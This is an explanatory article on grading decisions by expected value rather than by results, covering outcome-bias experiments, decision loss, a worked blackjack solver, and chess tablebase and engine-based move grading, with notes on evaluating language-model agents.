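# Grading agent decisions against game solvers, and what to use when no solver exists

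## How can a decision be graded apart from its result?

Grading a decision apart from its result means judging it by what the decision-maker could expect at the time. Decision analysts and serious chess and poker players have long drawn this distinction, and it now matters to people who test AI agents. Here, an agent is any decision-maker, whether a person, a game program, or a language model that acts over several steps. When the rules of a game are fully known, a program called a solver can compute the best choice, or the value of every choice, and an evaluator can compare the agent's choice with the solver's output. Writing software and running a business don't have fully known rules, so the evaluator needs a substitute for the solver.

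Without a reference for what each option is worth, an evaluator who grades by results can rank a bad bet above a good one. For example, a person may take $200 for certain or spin a wheel that pays $300 with probability 80% and otherwise nothing. The spin is worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, $40 more than the certain sum, but someone who makes this better bet can still lose and go home with $0. If the chance of winning is 50% instead, the spin is worth $150 on average, $50 less than the certain sum, but someone who takes it can still win and go home with $300. An evaluator comparing only those two results would put the bad bet $300 ahead of the good one.

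### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and the classic evidence is a set of five experiments on students in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70.

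Subjects reading medical stories could suspect that the doctor knew more than they did, so a later experiment used simple gambles, including the $200 offer above. The 40 subjects were told that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the person choosing had no other information. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the decision to spin at 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss. Their ratings of the decision to take the certain $200 also depended on what the wheel would have paid. They rated it at 15.1 if the wheel would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

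The last experiment set the result against the quality of the reasoning. Each of 111 students imagined a classmate choosing card decks for both of them, where a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was ordinary and the other held an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is a poor move after a red card, because the red card makes the unknown deck more attractive, but it is the right move after a black card. Judging by the reasoning, students should have trusted the classmate more after losses than after wins. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

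These samples were small. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the heart-surgery case with 692 online participants, each of whom read only one outcome. They found a large bias, with ratings after success and failure differing by 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and by 1.10 when the physician had. Seven of the eight people whom Baron and Hershey questioned after the first experiment said that outcomes should not count. In the replication, only 44 participants leaned toward that view, and the average answer to whether outcomes should count was above 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Those 44 still showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise because the group was so small. Many of the others may count the outcome because they believe they should,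 rather than by mistake.

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey grant that an evaluator who does not know what the decision-maker knew can learn something from the result, because a disaster makes it more likely that someone ignored a warning. A result also gives information about odds that nobody knew beforehand, as the red card does. But it is a mistake to let the result change the grade when the evaluator already has all the facts that the decision-maker had.

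Language models can pass the same error on to their own later runs. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 synthetic tasks, each with two tools and a log showing their success rates over at least 180 runs per tool. In a scripted run, an agent picked the more reliable tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson alongside the log and named the tool it would call next. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions named the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Much of this effect is arguably not bias. It was about 18 percentage points when the log did not say that failures were independent, so a recent failure might have pointed to a current fault. When the log ruled that out, the effect was about 4 points, and this is the part that is clearly an error.

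Most tests of AI agents cannot detect such errors because they report only whether the task succeeded. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) point out in *Instrumenting Failure* that sound decisions cannot be distinguished from lucky ones by success rate.

### Value, action value and decision loss

A two-step game is enough to define what should be graded instead of the result. The player can take $45 and stop, or flip a fair coin. If it lands tails, the game ends and the player gets nothing. If it lands heads, the player gets $100 and can either keep it or bet it on a 40% chance of $200.

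A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in every situation. Two policies for this game are "play, then keep" and "play, then stake". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how machines learn from reward, follows most of the field in using π(a | s) for the probability that policy π takes action a in situation s.

The *value* of a situation, V_π(s), is the expected final payoff from following π starting in s. The *action value*, Q_π(s, a), is the expected final payoff from taking action a in s and then following π, which in this role is called the *continuation policy*. V∗ and Q∗ are the values under the best possible policy.

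The numbers come from working backward from the later choice, where keeping is worth $100 and staking is worth 0.4 × $200 = $80, so V∗ is $100. At the start, playing is therefore worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $50 and banking is worth $45, so V∗ is $50.

The *decision loss* is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken:

loss(s, a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a)

Banking the $45 costs $5, and staking the $100 costs $20. Playing and keeping cost nothing, however the coin lands. A policy's average shortfall is the sum of these losses, each weighted by the chance of reaching that choice. For example, the policy "play, then stake" earns ½ × $80 = $40 on average, $10 less than the best policy, because it loses $20 at a choice the player reaches half the time.

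This assumes that the player keeps the $100 when the time comes. If the continuation policy is instead to always stake, playing is worth only $40 and banking is the better opening by $5. The grade for the same opening move is therefore reversed, even though the odds have not changed.

Research on AI agents usually calls this quantity regret. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to look something up, scores each step as V∗(o) − Q(o, a), where o is the set of records the agent has read so far. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which studies how far models should rely on imperfect partners, measures costs instead of payoffs, so it reverses the subtraction. It then divides the result by the gap between the best and worst actions at that point, which makes tasks in different units comparable. But when only two actions are available and their values differ,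 every mistake scores exactly 1, so the $5 and $20 errors above would count as equally bad.

### Four kinds of reference

The *reference policy* is the policy an evaluator grades an agent against. People use "solver" for several different methods of finding one, and these methods come with very different guarantees.

*Exact dynamic programming* applies the backward calculation above to every situation in the game. Under Bellman's optimality equation, the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, for the action that makes this sum largest. If the game must end, one backward pass gives exact values. If it can go on indefinitely and each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the program sweeps over all the situations repeatedly, and each sweep cuts the largest remaining error to at most γ times its size. With γ at 0.9, 44 sweeps bring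 the error below 1% of its starting size. The method requires every rule and every probability. It also requires a manageable number of situations, and each variable needed to describe them multiplies that number. *Reinforcement Learning* calls this difficulty by its usual name, the curse of dimensionality.

A *tablebase* stores the output of such a calculation for chess positions with few pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) describes how one is built. A program starts from finished positions and works backward until it has recorded the *minimax value* of every position with up to, say, six pieces. The minimax value is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. The table is never wrong about the positions it covers, but it needs a lot of storage. The seven-piece tables of that time took more than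 a hundred terabytes, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces.

Games with hidden information require an *equilibrium computation*. In poker, how much a bet is worth depends on how the opponent would play every hand they might hold, so the program has to find strategies for both players together. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy secures at least the game's value on average against any opponent, though it may not win as much as possible from a weak one. Programs only approximate an equilibrium, and they can measure the error as *exploitability*, the amount that a perfectly prepared opponent could win beyond the equilibrium result. For the five small games that Kingston and colleagues used, exploitability was at most 0.013% of the largest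 payoff, or about a cent where the top prize is $100.

A strong *engine*, such as the chess program Stockfish, offers no such guarantee. It searches a limited number of moves ahead and estimates the outcome from there, which is enough to beat every human player. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, an engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result under best play, which makes it hard to call the lower-scored move an error. Evaluators still use engines because nothing else covers the middle of a chess game. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) estimates regret as the difference between Stockfish's evaluations of the best move and the move the language model played. The paper reports medians so that penalty scores do not dominate the average, and it presents the figure as a complement to puzzle accuracy, not as a validated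 measure of playing strength.

### What a grade gains and what it assumes

Any of these references lets an evaluator grade each decision, whereas the result gives only one number for the whole game. Anderson and colleagues collected 24.6 million gradable moves from amateur games on one chess server, using only positions with six pieces or fewer.

The grades are also much less noisy than the results. Payouts from the 80% wheel have a standard deviation of $120, three times the $40 advantage of spinning. Calculating the expected value takes no spins, while an evaluator who saw only payouts would need about 36 before their average was two standard errors above $200.

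The grades also show where an error happened. In the two-step game, a player who plays, sees heads, stakes the $100 and wins gets the best result the game allows, despite making a $20 mistake at the later choice. A player who plays and sees tails ends with nothing without having made a mistake, and the two players' results differ because of luck.

Each of these grades depends on a stated payoff. Counting a refusal to spin the wheel as a $40 loss assumes that only expected dollars matter. If someone values $300 at 100 and $0 at 0, the spin is worth 80 to them, so they are right to take a certain $200 if they value it at more than 80. Baron and Hershey's subjects seem to have tended to value it that highly, since they rated taking the $200 above spinning even when the spin had won.

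A grade also depends on what information the reference uses. A *clairvoyant reference* uses facts the agent could not have known, such as where the wheel would stop. It would assign the unlucky spinner a $200 error and the lucky one none, which is outcome bias again. An *information-limited reference* uses only what the agent could see. *Seen Is Set in Stone* meets this condition by computing its values from the records the agent has already read, even though the evaluator has access to the hidden state of the world.

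The assumed continuation includes other players' choices as well as the agent's own. Tablebase grades are based on perfect play by the opponent. Suppose two moves both hold a draw, but one sets problems that real opponents often get wrong. Both moves get the same grade, although the more difficult one to answer wins more games. Anderson and colleagues mention a "softer" notion of blunder that would count the tamer move as a mistake. They use the strict version in their own analysis, but an evaluator who cares about results against ordinary players would have reason to choose the softer one.

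## How does a solver score every choice in blackjack?

Blackjack suits exact dynamic programming because the dealer makes no choices. The player tries to finish with a higher total than the dealer without going over 21. Number cards count at face value, picture cards count 10, and an ace counts 11, or 1 if 11 would take the hand over 21. The player sees their own two cards and one of the dealer's, the *upcard*, and can *hit* (take another card) repeatedly or *stand* (stop). A player who goes over 21, or *busts*, loses the bet at once. Otherwise, the dealer draws by a fixed rule after the player finishes. On the first two cards, the player may also double the bet and take exactly one more card, or split a pair into two hands with a bet on each.

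Blackjack rules vary by casino, so they have to be fixed first. In the example below, the dealer draws on 16 or less and stands on 17 or more, even if an ace is counting as 11. The dealer checks for a two-card 21 before the player acts, and a tie returns the bet. The player may not give up a hand to get half the bet back. The deck is endless, so every draw has a 4/13 chance of being worth 10 and a 1/13 chance of each other value. *Why the Player Never Wins in the Long Run at LA Blackjack* (1999) starts from the same simplification for a six-deck variant, because it keeps card probabilities constant.

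### Working back from the dealer's last card

The solver calculates the dealer's final totals, then the value of standing, then the value of hitting, following the order in *Finding Blackjack's Optimal Strategy in Real-time and Player's Expected Win* (Solowiej, 2008).

Start with a dealer on a hard 16, meaning a 16 in which no ace counts as 11. One more card gives each total from 17 to 21 with probability 1/13 and a bust with probability 8/13. A dealer on a hard 15 can reach, say, 18 by drawing a 3, or by drawing an ace and then a 2, so the chance is 1/13 + 1/13 × 1/13 = 14/169. Working down through the lower totals in this way gives the dealer's chances for any upcard. For the two upcards used here, given that the dealer does not have a two-card 21, they are:

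| Upcard | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | Bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 37.1% | 3.7% | 23.0% |
| 7 | 36.9% | 13.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 26.2% |

The endless deck does little harm at this stage. For a single real deck, Solowiej gets bust chances of 23.2% and 26.0%.

Standing is worth the chance that the dealer busts or finishes lower, minus the chance that the dealer finishes higher. A player standing on 16 can win only if the dealer busts. Against a dealer's 10, standing is worth 0.2298 − 0.7702 = −0.5404 bets. Against a 7, it is worth −0.4754.

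A player who hits a hard 16 busts with probability 8/13. Otherwise, the player reaches a total from 17 to 21 and should stand, because hitting again is worse. Against a dealer's 10, standing on those five totals is worth −0.420, −0.178, 0.063, 0.555 and 0.963. Each total has a 1/13 chance, so hitting is worth their sum divided by 13, minus 8/13 for the busts, or −0.5398. The same calculation for hitting against a 7 gives −0.4148.

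| Hard 16 against | Stand | Hit | Decision loss from standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5404 | −0.5398 | 0.0006 |
| 7 | −0.4754 | −0.4148 | 0.0606 |

On a $100 bet, standing instead of making the best play costs the player an average of 6 cents against the 10 and $6.06 against the 7. Both hands lose money on average whatever the player does.

A 1950s equation for the difference between drawing and standing, given in Ford's *Summary of "The Optimum Strategy in Blackjack"*, shows why the first hand is so close. Drawing and busting when the dealer would also have bust turns a win into a loss, a difference of two bets. Against a 10, this costs 2 × 8/13 × 0.2298 = 0.2828 bets on average, while draws that tie or beat the dealer's finished hand gain 0.2834. Against a 7, the cost is 0.3228 and the gain is 0.3834, largely because the dealer often stops on 17, which any total from 18 to 21 beats.

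Doubling is worth twice the average value of standing after exactly one more card, and splitting a pair is worth twice the value of playing one of its cards as a new hand. The value of a whole round is the average value of the best option for every starting hand and upcard, weighted by how often each combination comes up.

### From desk calculators to exact values

Roger Baldwin, Wilbert Cantey, Herbert Maisel and James McDermott published the first accurate strategy of this kind in 1956. They were soldiers who spent eight months working it out on Army desk calculators, according to GGB News' *Blackjack Groundbreaker Baldwin Dies*. The mathematician Edward Thorp read their article before a trip to Las Vegas in 1958 and played using a palm-sized card of their strategy, according to UCI Libraries' *a winning hand*.

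Thorp then ran the calculation on an IBM 704 computer, which removed many of the approximations. *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One* (1961) put the player's expectation with a full deck at −0.21% of the bet, where Baldwin's group had found −0.62%. The program could also handle a deck with any cards missing, so Thorp could work out when the remaining cards favored the player. His book *Beat the Dealer* (1962) brought the method to the public.

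A real deck makes the calculation longer because each card seen changes the odds of the next. *Snackjack* (Ethier and Lee, 2019) counts 19,620 decision points and 48,532 possible sequences of dealer cards for a single deck. It reports that the player's expectation under rules once standard on the Las Vegas Strip is +0.04% with one deck and −0.54% with six. These expectations are small differences between large sums, so approximations that barely matter for one hand can change whether the player or the house has the edge.

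### Splitting a result into losses and luck

Once every situation has a value, the result of a round can be divided exactly into what the player gave away and what the cards did. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the situations in the order they occur, and aₜ the action taken in sₜ. The payoff comes only at the end, so the value of the last situation is the payoff itself. From one situation to the next, the value changes by

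V∗(sₜ₊₁) − V∗(sₜ) = [V∗(sₜ₊₁) − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ)] − [V∗(sₜ) − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ)]

The second bracket is the decision loss. The first is luck: how much better or worse the next situation turned out than the action led one to expect. Its average is zero, since Q∗(sₜ, aₜ) is by definition the average of V∗(sₜ₊₁) over the cards that might come. When these changes are added up over the round, every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, which leaves

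result = V∗(s₀) − (sum of decision losses) + (sum of luck terms)

Here are four ways for a 16 against a 7 to end, counted from the moment the player must choose:

| What happens | Starting value | Decision loss | Luck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player stands, dealer busts | −0.4148 | 0.0606 | +1.4754 | +1 |
| Player stands, dealer makes 17 or more | −0.4148 | 0.0606 | −0.5246 | −1 |
| Player hits, draws a 10 and busts | −0.4148 | 0 | −0.5852 | −1 |
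| Player hits, draws a 5, dealer also makes 21 | −0.4148 | 0 | +1.3407, then −0.9259 | 0 |

The first player won despite making a mistake, and the third lost without making one. A player who stands has a 26.2% chance of the good luck in the first row and a 73.8% chance of the bad luck in the second, so luck averages to zero when weighted by these chances. An evaluator can use the same identity to correct match results for luck, as described under "How do value estimates take luck out of a match result?"

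Averaged over many rounds, the luck terms vanish. What remains is a special case of the *performance difference lemma*, proved by Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

V∗(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = the expected sum of decision losses when the player follows π

This is the same weighted sum of losses we used for the two-step game. Kakade and Langford's version covers any two policies, not just an optimal policy and a player's, and lets later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Their proof uses the same cancellation.

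Weighting a mistake by how often it comes up greatly changes its measured cost. A player who always stands when dealt 10-6 or 9-7 against a 7, but otherwise plays perfectly, faces that situation about once in 220 rounds, so the habit costs 0.0606 / 220, or about 0.00028 bets per round. The same habit against a 10 comes up about once in 60 rounds but costs only 0.00001 bets per round.

The loss for each choice must assume optimal play afterwards. In the two-step game, banking the $45 was the right opening for a player who would otherwise have gone on to stake the $100. If the losses assume the player's own later choices instead, this player makes no mistake at any choice they reach, yet they earn $5 less than the best policy. Kakade and Langford explain that, in general, when action values assume the player's own continuation, the gap to optimal play depends on the situations that optimal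 play would visit, which the player may never reach.

Even with optimal values, two players' average losses come from different mixes of situations. The section "Why can an agent choose worse-graded steps and succeed more often?" covers whether to compare them on a shared set instead.

### How many rounds the grades save

Results alone are a slow way to find a weak player. Bordeu and Castro (2025), in *Optimal Blackjack Betting Strategies Through Dynamic Programming and Expected Utility Theory*, put the standard deviation of a round at about 1.105 bets under fairly restrictive eight-deck rules. More freedom to split and double raises it. At 1.15 bets, a gap of 0.01 bets per round from a known optimal value equals two standard errors after

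(2 × 1.15 / 0.01)² = 52,900 rounds

At 1.105 the figure is about 48,800. Even this understates what the evaluator needs, because when the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the estimate falls below that threshold half the time.

If the same gap of 0.01 comes from a mistake that costs 0.1 bets in one round out of ten, the standard deviation of the decision losses is only 0.03 bets, and the same formula gives 36 rounds. The difference is larger for rarer mistakes, such as standing on 16 against a dealer's 7. Detecting that habit from results, which have a standard deviation of 1.105 bets, would take about 64 million rounds, while detecting it from graded decisions would take roughly 900.

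An evaluator who can ask the player what they would do needs even fewer. If the player always makes the same choice in the same situation, one answer per situation is enough, because the solver can calculate how often each situation arises.

### Choices hidden in the reference

The loss figures above depend on the rules as well as the cards. Some casinos let the player surrender, which means giving up half the bet to end the hand, so surrendering is worth −0.5 bets. If surrender is allowed, hitting a 16 against a 10 is no longer the best choice and becomes a mistake of 0.04 bets. With a 16 against a 7, surrender doesn't change the loss figures because hitting is worth more than −0.5 bets.

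The best play also depends on which cards the player is assumed to consider. *Basic strategy* usually means the best play for someone who ignores cards from earlier rounds, but Ethier and Lee point out that the term has several interpretations. One version depends only on the hand's total, and another on the exact cards in it. For a single deck, the advice on Numericana, a mathematics reference site, is to stand on a 16 of three or more cards against a ten. Such a hand has often used up some of the small cards that would have helped it. A grader that uses only the total would count that stand as a mistake.

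Card counters also keep a tally of the high and low cards played and divide it by the number of decks left, which gives the *true count*. A high true count means that the remaining cards include more tens and aces than usual. Blackjack Odds Trainer's *Do You Hit 16 Against a 10?* advises counters to stand on 16 against a 10 whenever the true count is zero or more. The count can decide this play because hitting and standing are nearly tied without it.

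The loss from a wrong choice can be much larger. Thorp found that a deck with no fives gives the player an expectation of +3.29% and requires its own strategy. For an endless deck without fives, the calculation above gives −0.565 for standing on 16 against a 10 and −0.673 for hitting. Hitting, as basic strategy recommends, therefore loses 0.108 bets more than standing, a far larger loss than the one from wrongly standing against a 7.

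Whether to mark that hit as a mistake depends on what the player could have known. If they sat through the earlier rounds with every card face up, an information-limited reference may use those cards. If they have just joined the table, a reference that marks the hit as a mistake is clairvoyant, because it uses cards they had no chance to see.

Bordeu and Castro found that basic strategy returned an average of −0.79% per round, while a strategy that adapted to the exact remaining cards returned −0.56%. By the performance difference lemma, a player who follows basic strategy perfectly therefore has an average loss of about 0.0023 bets per round relative to the adaptive strategy, and zero relative to basic strategy. They call the adaptive strategy "semi-optimal" because they simplified how it handles splits, so the true gap may be slightly larger.

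The last choice is the player's objective. The adaptive strategy had a positive expectation, or edge, in 21.9% of rounds, and in those rounds the edge averaged 0.81% of the bet. A player who cares only about expected winnings should bet the maximum in each of them, which can quickly empty a bankroll. Bordeu and Castro instead choose bet sizes by *expected utility*, which gives less weight to each extra dollar as wealth grows. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common choice, the player should bet a fraction of the bankroll roughly equal to the edge divided by the variance, or about 0.65% in an average favorable round.

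Bordeu and Castro apply this caution only to the size of the bet and play each hand to maximize expected winnings. That is close to right for small bets. But doubling down doubles the amount at risk, so a cautious player should sometimes refuse it. With an ace and a 2 against a dealer's 6 in a two-deck game, Solowiej values hitting at 0.165 bets and doubling at 0.205. For someone maximizing the logarithm of wealth, the added risk outweighs that 0.04-bet advantage once the original bet exceeds about 3% of the bankroll. A grader that scores choices by expected winnings would mark the refusal to double as an error.

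### Language models at the table

Good tests of language models against basic strategy are scarce, even though they would cost little to run. *gAImble*, a student thesis (Wolff, 2025), uses basic strategy as a baseline for GPT, Gemini and Claude, but it tests whether their win rates differ by more than 2% from the average player's 42%. If that means two percentage points, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 2,400 hands per model.

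Ranking choices by win rate can also put the wrong one first. Standing on 16 against a dealer's 10 wins 23.0% of the time and hitting wins 20.0%, yet hitting is slightly better because it ties another 5.9% of the time.

Finxter's *Stop Testing LLMs with Poetry* describes a more direct test by Thomas Taylor, in which models make the same small decisions repeatedly and their answers are checked against basic strategy. Some models do well, and the others fail in different patterns. Counting how often a model agrees with the basic strategy table would be a crude score, because it would treat the 0.0006-bet and 0.0606-bet mistakes as equal.

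Other work uses blackjack for different purposes. *View From Above* (Chopra, Li and Haimes, 2024) had models draw the cards rather than play the hands, and found that the draws were far from random. One small model, Llama 3 8B, never produced a face card. In *Learning to Play Blackjack* (2026), a language model decides the order in which to introduce actions such as hitting and splitting to a separate learning program, but does not play the hands itself.

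A model may also have memorized the widely published basic strategy chart. Removing the fives from the deck, as Thorp did, would help distinguish recall from calculation. The solver can score the altered game just as easily, and a model that repeats the usual answer for 16 against a 10 would lose 0.108 bets.

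## How are chess moves graded, and must the engine outplay the player?

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so under perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. Nobody can compute those results for a full board, so evaluators use two references: tablebases, which are exact but cover only positions with few pieces, and engines, which can score any position but are sometimes wrong. An engine can rank players stronger than itself in roughly the right order if it scores thousands of their moves, but it has to be right about a single move to call that move an error.

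### Exact grades from tablebases

To build a tablebase, a program lists every legal arrangement of a set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black. It marks stalemates as drawn and checkmates as lost for the player to move, then works backward. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The program goes through the list repeatedly until a pass settles no new positions. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to solve the smaller sets first.

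The results can surprise experts. Players had long believed that when a king and rook defend against a king and queen, the rook must stay close to its king. Regan describes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* how computers showed that the rook can leave its king and avoid capture for up to 31 moves. In 1978, the programmer Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win this ending against a program that defended perfectly. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Browne failed on his first attempt. After much study, he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

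A tablebase marks Browne's starting position as a win both times, but a winning position doesn't help a player who cannot carry out the win (this problem is discussed further in "Why can an agent choose worse-graded steps and succeed more often?"). The 50-move rule also turns some long wins into draws, so a tablebase is exact only for the version of the rules it uses.

Anderson and colleagues used six-piece tables to study what makes people err. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the minimax value, turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out lost positions, because no move can make those worse. Their data included 880,000 decisions from international tournaments in addition to the 24.6 million amateur decisions.

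They measured the difficulty of a position mainly by its *blunder potential*, β, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple rule fits the data quite well: a player is k times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

β / (β + k(1 − β))

The best fit is a k of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players, which gives these chances:

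| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

By this rule, a tournament player in a dangerous position blunders about three times as often as an amateur in a fairly safe one. The same pattern appears in the actual games, where players with an Elo rating of 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 90% than players rated 1200 did at 30%. A 400-point Elo advantage means an expected score of about 0.91 per game, counting a draw as half a win.

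To compare difficulty with skill and time, Anderson and colleagues built a sample in which half the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program that used only the difficulty of the position classified 75% of the decisions correctly. Its accuracy was 55% with only the two players' ratings and 53% with only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the difficulty measures did not improve on 75%.

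Skill does matter, but a single move is weak evidence of a player's skill. Among decisions made in exactly the same position, ratings alone predicted 62% correctly. A player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200 because small differences add up over many moves. In a few common positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones. A player's blunder rate therefore depends heavily on which positions they reach, and two players' rates are hard to compare without accounting for those positions.

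### From centipawns to winning chances

An engine scores a position in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. In a traditional engine, a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350 centipawns, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. Newer engines estimate the score with a neural network. Both kinds look ahead some number of *plies* (a ply is one move by one side), score the positions they reach, and work backward to score the current position, assuming that each side picks its best continuation.

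The *centipawn loss* of a move is the score of the engine's best move minus the score of the move played. This is the decision loss from earlier, with the engine's estimates in place of exact values. The *average centipawn loss* is the mean of this loss over a player's moves in a game. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *VAM* to grade language models they trained to play chess.

A centipawn matters more in some positions than in others. Losing a pawn when the game is level can decide it, while a player who is a queen ahead will probably win anyway. The chess site Lichess therefore converts scores into winning chances. Its formula, as Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, give it, simplifies to

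winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

| Score before the move | Score after | Chance before | Chance after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 50.0% | 40.9% | 9.1 |
| +900 | +800 | 96.5% | 95.0% | 1.5 |

Both moves lose 100 centipawns, but the loss from a level position counts six times as much. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, reached a similar scale by a different method. In more than 150,000 games, they found that players' average errors in centipawns grew with the size of the advantage. Measuring scores by the natural logarithm of 1 plus the advantage in pawns removed most of this effect. On that scale, the two losses in the table are 0.69 and 0.11, a ratio of 6.6.

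No single curve fits all players, because strong players convert an advantage more reliably. Regan plotted engine scores against the points that players went on to earn, and the curve was about 60% steeper for players rated in the 2600s than for those in the 1600s. If the Lichess formula were right for the weaker group, losing a pawn from a level position would lower their expected score by 9 percentage points and the stronger group's by about 14.

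Several settings change the score a player gets for the same moves:

- The choice of engine and how far it looks ahead. Guid and Bratko, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, list scores for one position from 1914 by ten programs, all looking 12 plies ahead. They range from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns, and two versions of one program gave −0.35 and 0.00.
- Caps on large losses. Without a cap, a single 900-centipawn blunder adds 22.5 to the average over a 40-move game. Regan and Haworth stopped the search for any move more than four pawns worse than the best one, and left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.
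- The score for a forced mate, which has no natural value in centipawns. Kolasani and colleagues set it at 1,000, equivalent to a 97.5% winning chance. But if the engine gives an ordinary score of +1,500, or 99.6%, a player who then forces mate appears to lose two points.
- Which moves count. Regan and Haworth skipped the first eight turns of each game, since players often know their openings by heart.
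- The cutoff for an error. Kolasani and colleagues call a move a "mistake" if it costs at least 20 points of winning chance, while Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, set the line at 10. From a level position, these cutoffs correspond to about 230 and 110 centipawns.

A deeper engine search does not always reduce the measured loss. Guid and Bratko found that average losses fell at first as the engine's own choices improved, but could rise again at greater depths. Engines tend to score a winning position higher the deeper they search, which increases the measured loss for every missed best move. Guid and Bratko recommend using a fixed search depth for all players rather than a fixed time per move.

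### Can a weaker engine grade stronger players?

In 2006, Guid and Bratko used the engine Crafty to grade the moves of 14 world champions in their championship matches. Crafty looked 12 plies ahead and was rated at most 2620, while Garry Kasparov, one of the champions, had passed 2800. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss per move.

Riis (2006) objected in *Computer analysis of world champions* that the study only measured which champion played most like Crafty. By this method, Crafty would come first with a loss of zero, and much stronger engines would do worse. Crafty also missed some of the champions' best ideas. In a 2001 game against Nigel Short, Kasparov made a crushing bishop move that Crafty marked down by more than two pawns and did not rank among its 20 best moves.

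Other readers had complained that Crafty was too weak to grade stronger players. Guid and Bratko answered them in a letter, which they wrote independently of Riis's review but which appeared alongside it. Their answer rests on a simple calculation. Suppose three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the engine finds it 70% of the time. Each position also has ten inferior moves, all equally likely as mistakes. The engine credits a player with the best move when both find it or when both make the same mistake. For a player who is right with probability p, an engine that is right with probability q, and n inferior moves, the credited share is

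pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n

The three players score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These figures are far too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is as weak as the engine gains no advantage. The ranking stays correct as long as q is above 1/(n + 1), so here the engine needs to be right only slightly more than one time in eleven. However, a weaker engine shrinks the gaps between players, so detecting them takes more positions.

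The calculation assumes that the engine's mistakes are independent of the players' mistakes, but Riis's objection implies that some players share the engine's style. If the weakest player made exactly the same mistakes as the engine, that player would score 100% and rank first. Grading more positions would not help, because the same error would recur in all of them.

Later tests mostly supported Guid and Bratko. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz stayed in the same order at every search depth Guid and Bratko tried, with Crafty and with three stronger engines. The strongest of these, Rybka 3, also ranked most of the champions much as Crafty had. But Rybka ranked Kasparov above Anatoly Karpov, while Crafty did the reverse, and it rated Bobby Fischer's play considerably higher than Crafty did. Crafty was good enough to distinguish Capablanca's play from Steinitz's but not to reliably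 rank players who were close, and similarity between a player's style and the engine's may have influenced those rankings.

The size of the losses depended on the engine. Shredder's averages were close to Crafty's, but those of Rybka 2 and Rybka 3 were very different. A player's score is only an average difference from one engine's choices at one depth, so Guid and Bratko reject the conclusion some readers drew from Kasparov's score, that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves. The score is useful for comparing players graded with the same settings.

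### Allowing for easy positions

Capablanca's low average loss also needs correcting for the kind of chess he played. Guid and Bratko point out that he tended toward simple positions, where everyone makes fewer errors. A champion who sought complicated positions could have a higher average loss than Capablanca, even if Capablanca would have chosen worse moves in those same positions.

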